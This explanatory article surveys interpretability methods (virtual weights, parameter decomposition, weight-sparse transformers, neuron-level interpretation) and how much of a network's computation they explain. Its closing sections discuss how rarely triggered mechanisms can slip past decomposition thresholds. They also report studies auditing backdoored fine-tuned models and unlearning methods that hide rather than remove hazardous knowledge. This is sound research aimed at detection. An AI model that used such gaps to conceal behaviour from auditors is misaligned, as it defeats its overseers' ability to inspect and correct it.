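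Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. But even with 85% of the virtual weights gone, there were still 17 times as many virtual weights as original ones. Keeping only 1%, roughly the number of original weights, made the model perform much worse.

Measuring helpfulness gave a similar result. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had a positive average effect and 12.7% had no effect. Some of the positive effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but the rest still imply tens of millions of helpful virtual weights.

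Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6%, or about 45 million, account for 99%. Even 8 million is nearly three times the number of weights in the original model. These estimates ignore interactions between weights, as do pruning scores that treat each weight separately.

These results help explain part of the dispute over spare capacity. The model represents "IN" with 256 numbers, and each of them affects all 4,096 virtual weights from "IN" to the next-token scores. Training can't adjust the connection to "utions" without changing others, so a harmful connection can remain if the numbers behind it improve other predictions enough. A network can therefore make full use of its original weights even if most of its virtual weights are useless. Turner and colleagues removed only virtual weights,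 so their results don't show how many of the original 2.9 million weights the model needs.

The model was also tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Effectiveness ranged over about ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between effective and ineffective weights. Some harmful weights were moderately effective. Both scores are averages over text, so they would miss most connections that matter only on rare inputs.

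Neither score is practical for all the virtual weights of a large model. Another method needs less computation and adjusts the weights to favor connections between features that are often active together. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), the adjusted weights can differ greatly from the originals and depend on the text used to calculate them, so they no longer describe the network independently of its inputs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that methods that try to separate intended connections from interference by splitting up the weights themselves haven't been tested in cases where the true interference is known.

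### Would other components give a simpler picture?

Turner and colleagues suspect that the number of helpful connections reflects their choice of components more than the model. Some of the transcoder's features had several unrelated meanings, and the attention heads probably did too. Tokens can also be an inefficient unit. If any of 1,000 word endings can come before any of 1,000 word beginnings, describing this token by token takes a million connections. Using two categories, "ending" and "beginning", takes 2,001, one for each token's membership and one between the categories.

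Some researchers argue that a language model's own neurons are better units of analysis than they seemed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that appeared to have several unrelated meanings. In preliminary checks of a model with 32 billion weights, about 90% of neurons had one main role when positive and negative activations were counted separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity can be described about as sparsely with its feed-forward neurons as with features extracted by a separate network.

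A neuron can also seem to mix unrelated concepts because it responds to unrelated inputs, even when its effect is the same for each. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

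Giving every neuron a clear meaning wouldn't eliminate interference weights. The connection from "IN" to "utions" links two tokens whose meanings are already clear, and it exists because they share 256 dimensions with everything else. Neurons in different layers are also connected through a limited number of shared dimensions, so the virtual weights between them can interfere in the same way.

Even when only a small share of neurons is active, there can be a lot to explain. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in selected blocks of a mixture-of-experts model, choosing them anew on each run, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token if the loss could rise by the same 2.9%. In Google's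 Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of non-mixture models. Different tokens can need different neurons, so an explanation of the whole model would have to cover more neurons than these per-token counts.

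## Methods that isolate the weights a network uses

A network can need nearly all of its weights overall and still use only a small part of them on each input. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), used earlier to illustrate singular values, is the sum of two matrices. One has 1.5 in every position, and the other has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Only the first affects the output for the input (1, 1), and only the second affects it for (1, −1). If one input in 1,000 is (1, −1) and the rest are (1, 1), the second matrix has no effect on 99.9% of outputs, but deleting it would change the others from (1, −1) to (0, 0).

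All four original weights contribute to both jobs, so deleting single weights can't separate the jobs. Parameter decomposition is meant to find the underlying parts. Some researchers instead train networks in which most weights must be zero, and others argue that ordinary neurons are already clear enough to interpret. Each approach leaves part of the network unexplained, and that part could include rare or concealed behaviour.

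### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a single direction in the space of all a network's weights would correspond to a fact such as "the sky is blue", even though the network might store that fact in many neurons across several layers. Changing the weights along that direction would alter the output only when the network uses the fact.

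Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the full list of weights θ\* as a sum of components *P*₁ + *P*₂ + …, each as long as θ\* itself. It trains the components to reduce three losses:

- Faithfulness is the mean squared difference between θ\* and the sum of the components. Without this loss, the components could imitate the network's outputs using unrelated weights.
- Minimality is the difference between the network's output on an input and the output of a network built from only a few components. The method uses slopes to estimate each component's effect on the output, and keeps the components with the largest effects.
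- Simplicity is the sum of λ^*p* over the singular values λ of the active components, with *p* between 0 and 1. If *p* is ½, one singular value of 4 costs 2, but four singular values of 1 cost 4. This favours components that involve few directions. Without it, the whole network could count as one component that is active on every input.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One represented more features than it had dimensions, one computed more functions than it had neurons, and one spread its functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms with small errors in all three. But every component needs as much memory as the whole network, which makes the method impractical for large models.

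### Removing components in any combination

Stochastic parameter decomposition, the next version, reduced the memory needed by splitting each weight matrix separately. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built on it to decompose a complete small language model. They write each matrix as

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term *uv*ᵀ, called a subcomponent, responds to one direction *v* in the layer's input and produces one direction *u* in its output. The sum resembles a singular value decomposition, but the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. The remainder Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't reproduce. A subcomponent of a 768 by 768 matrix can be stored as 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824.

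A second network predicts the importance *g* of each subcomponent on each token, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a number *m* between *g* and 1 and checks whether the language model's predictions change. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 therefore stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be shrunk by any amount or removed, and the predictions should stay the same. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, minimizes a weighted sum of five losses.

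| Loss | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Random removal | KL divergence between the original and new predictions when each *m* is random |
| Adversarial removal | The same divergence when an algorithm searches for the most damaging values of *m* |
| Importance | Σ *g*^*p* over the subcomponents, averaged over tokens |
| Frequency | Σ *g*^*p* log₂(1 + *G*), averaged over tokens, where *G* is a subcomponent's total *g*^*p* over the batch |
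| Remainder | Mean squared size of the entries of Δ |

The frequency loss favors splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs. Suppose a subcomponent has an importance of 1 on 200 tokens in a batch of 1,000. Its frequency loss is 0.2 × log₂ 201, or 1.53. Splitting it into two subcomponents, each with an importance of 1 on a different half of those tokens, lowers the combined loss to 0.2 × log₂ 101, or 1.33.

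The removal losses stop this splitting from going too far. Without them, the method could create a separate subcomponent for every training example and mark only that one as important for that example. This would reproduce the network's outputs perfectly, but as a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. The removal losses exclude this solution because they require the predictions to hold under any combination of removals, and the subcomponents made for other examples would interfere whenever they stayed in.

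The same requirement deals with two difficulties in pruning. If one component raises a score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 5, so both count as important. If either of two neurons is enough to detect cats, at least one has to count as important, and the pressure to use few components favours marking only one.

### A small language model in 9,972 pieces

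Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which contain about 28 million weights. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 had an average importance above one in a million. The network used an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, per token.

Storing 205 subcomponents takes between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1–3% of the 28 million weights, depending on which matrices they belong to. Storing all 9,972, which are needed to describe the model's behaviour on all text, takes between 15 and 38 million numbers, roughly as many as the original matrices contain. The decomposition is evidence that most of the network is unused on any one token, but not that most of it is unused on every token. These percentages don't count individual weights, because a subcomponent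 normally involves every weight in its matrix.

In the second layer, two subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens were important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, whereas another responded to the word "it". The share of capacity in use also varied between matrices. The second layer's query matrix could contain 768 independent directions, but only 15 of its subcomponents passed the importance threshold.

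When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number in use therefore doesn't simply reflect how many are available. With transcoders, the wider substitutes for feed-forward layers described earlier, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

To test one subcomponent's role, Bushnaq and colleagues edited its output direction so that the model would put an "o" in emoticons. The edit worked, but it disturbed other predictions more than an adapter trained on 947 examples did. An adapter trained on only ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the edit did, but it disturbed other text more. The researchers had picked a behaviour that seemed to depend on very few subcomponents, so other edits may be harder.

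The subcomponents also may not be the network's only natural parts. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a set of weights can have more than one decomposition unless something else constrains the choice. Their method decomposes the activations at the same time and ties each weight component to the features it reads or writes. They applied it to Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, so parameter decomposition is no longer limited to small models. But different methods may still give different counts of components.

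### What the decomposition leaves out

The selected subcomponents don't fully reproduce the small model's predictions. For each altered version, the last column of the table shows what fraction of its original training the model had completed when it had the same loss. All the altered versions leave out Δ.

| What remains | Loss | Rise in loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 0 | 100% |
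| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 0.01 nats | 82.4% |
| Important subcomponents and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 0.13 nats | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 nats | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 nats | 8.0% |

With only the 205 or so subcomponents supposedly needed for a typical token, the model predicts about as well as it did after 12% of its training. The loss is lower when random amounts of the others are kept too, so some of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents must improve the model's predictions.

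Deliberately chosen removals do much more damage. When an algorithm searched for a harmful combination for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions reached 0.83. After 320 steps it reached 40.2, even though the algorithm altered only subcomponents that were supposed to be at least partly unimportant.

Many tiny effects can add up to this damage without any hidden mechanism. Suppose 10,000 unused subcomponents each raise or lower a score by 0.001 at random. Together they typically change it by about 0.1, because most of the effects cancel. If an algorithm removes only those that lower the score, the remaining 5,000 or so raise it by about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that such subcomponents are slightly involved in the computation, but think leaving them out usually gives a better explanation, since it is much shorter and fails only in extremely rare cases. They don't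 know how robust a decomposition should be.

Someone looking for concealment would need the explanation to hold in extremely rare cases. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 on one token in a billion, and 0 on the rest, has an average importance of 10⁻⁹, a thousandth of the threshold. The researchers would count it as unused even if its predicted importance were correct on every token. The prediction could also be wrong, because the network that makes it learns from a sample of text that may not contain the rare token.

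Unlike pruning, decomposition discards nothing. The subcomponents and Δ add up exactly to the original matrices, so a mechanism concealed in those matrices must still be somewhere in the sum. An investigator could examine the 28,940 subcomponents below the threshold, but would have few examples of text from which to work out what they do. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest decomposing a model for a particular subset of data, which would help an investigator who already suspected what kind of text triggers the mechanism.

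### Training with most weights at zero

Researchers can also make the network itself simpler by forcing most of its weights to zero during training. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They then pruned these models, and ordinary dense models with a similar loss on general text, to find the smallest circuit (a set of nodes, such as neurons, and the connections between them) that could perform each of several simple tasks. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average than those in the dense models.

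Gao and colleagues also found that the circuits were necessary. When they removed a circuit's few nodes and left the rest of the network in place, performance on the task fell severely. If the network had contained many duplicate parts, others might have taken over. But the size of a circuit depends on how accurate it has to be, since the researchers could make the circuits as accurate as they wanted by adding connections.

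*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for explanations of single weights. It examines one of Gao and colleagues' models, trained on computer code, and a pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the sparse models' non-zero weights had their own explanation, a far larger fraction than in the dense 70-million-weight Pythia model. In a dense model, the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits.

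Sparsity weakens these models, which the paper describes as keeping only some ability to model language. The results also don't show that an ordinary model has as many unused weights as a sparse one has zeros, because training under the restriction produces a different network, much as retraining after pruning does.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that convert the activations of each model into those of the other. A forward pass can then use layers from both models and still predict text well, so the sparse model could help explain the dense one.

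A weight of exactly zero has no effect on any input, so it needs no explanation. The unexplained weights are the non-zero ones that researchers have not interpreted or that lie outside the circuits they studied. Even a weight inside a circuit may do something else on other text. When bridges link a sparse copy to a dense model, a copy trained on ordinary text could match the dense model almost perfectly without learning what it does on one token in a billion. An investigator who studied only the copy would miss that behaviour.

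### Reading ordinary neurons

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These shares depend on how strong an activation must be to count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the increase since then to better tools and newer models.

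Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. A version with the same size and training data but an improved design had a last layer in which 99–100% of the neurons were easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had neurons for broad categories, such as cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This suggests that the extra neurons in a larger network make finer distinctions instead of going unused, but it doesn't show how much worse the network would perform without them.

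Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. Facts seem to be more widely spread. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, which makes it easier to follow information through a model.

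A better test of an explanation is whether it predicts what a neuron does. Tigges and colleagues gave a language model short descriptions of neurons, and it could distinguish passages that would activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They then switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The description therefore missed more than a quarter of the neuron's measurable effect, even where the neuron was most active.

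inneratom-ai also left out a shared block that every token passes through when it found that the model hardly needs the weakest 92.2% of activations. With that block included, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced that to 12% with the same 2.9% rise in loss.

As with pruning, average loss can rise only slightly even when the effects on rare inputs are large. The unexplained neurons could matter too. A model with a million neurons has two million positive and negative sides, so 2–4% of them would be 40,000 to 80,000 sides.

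Being able to interpret a network's neurons doesn't show how many of its weights are informative. A neuron may have thousands of incoming weights, and its role could be clear whether it depended on only 50 of them or on all of them, with each making a small contribution.

Some researchers think the case is overstated. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's 90%, because knowing what a neuron responds to is much less than knowing how a model produces its answers.

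testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replies to both Goodfire papers by recalling why people began this research. One aim was to find problematic behaviour that developers had not anticipated. Measurements of loss on ordinary text are weak evidence that a method can do that.

### Looking for hidden behaviour in the neurons

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models fine-tuned to have backdoors or other hidden behaviours. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the model before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

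They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during the original training. This fits the earlier evidence that some backdoors share weights with general abilities. Searching only the part of a model that a method classifies as noise could therefore miss concealed behaviour as easily as ignoring that part would.

In a second experiment, Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying the neurons helped show how. So a low score on a test of that knowledge is poor evidence that the weights no longer contain it.

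The auditor could narrow the search in the fine-tuned models by comparing them with an earlier version that lacked the behaviour. If a behaviour arose during the original training, there would be no such version to compare with, and the auditor might have to examine all the neurons, including their weak activations, without knowing which inputs to try.
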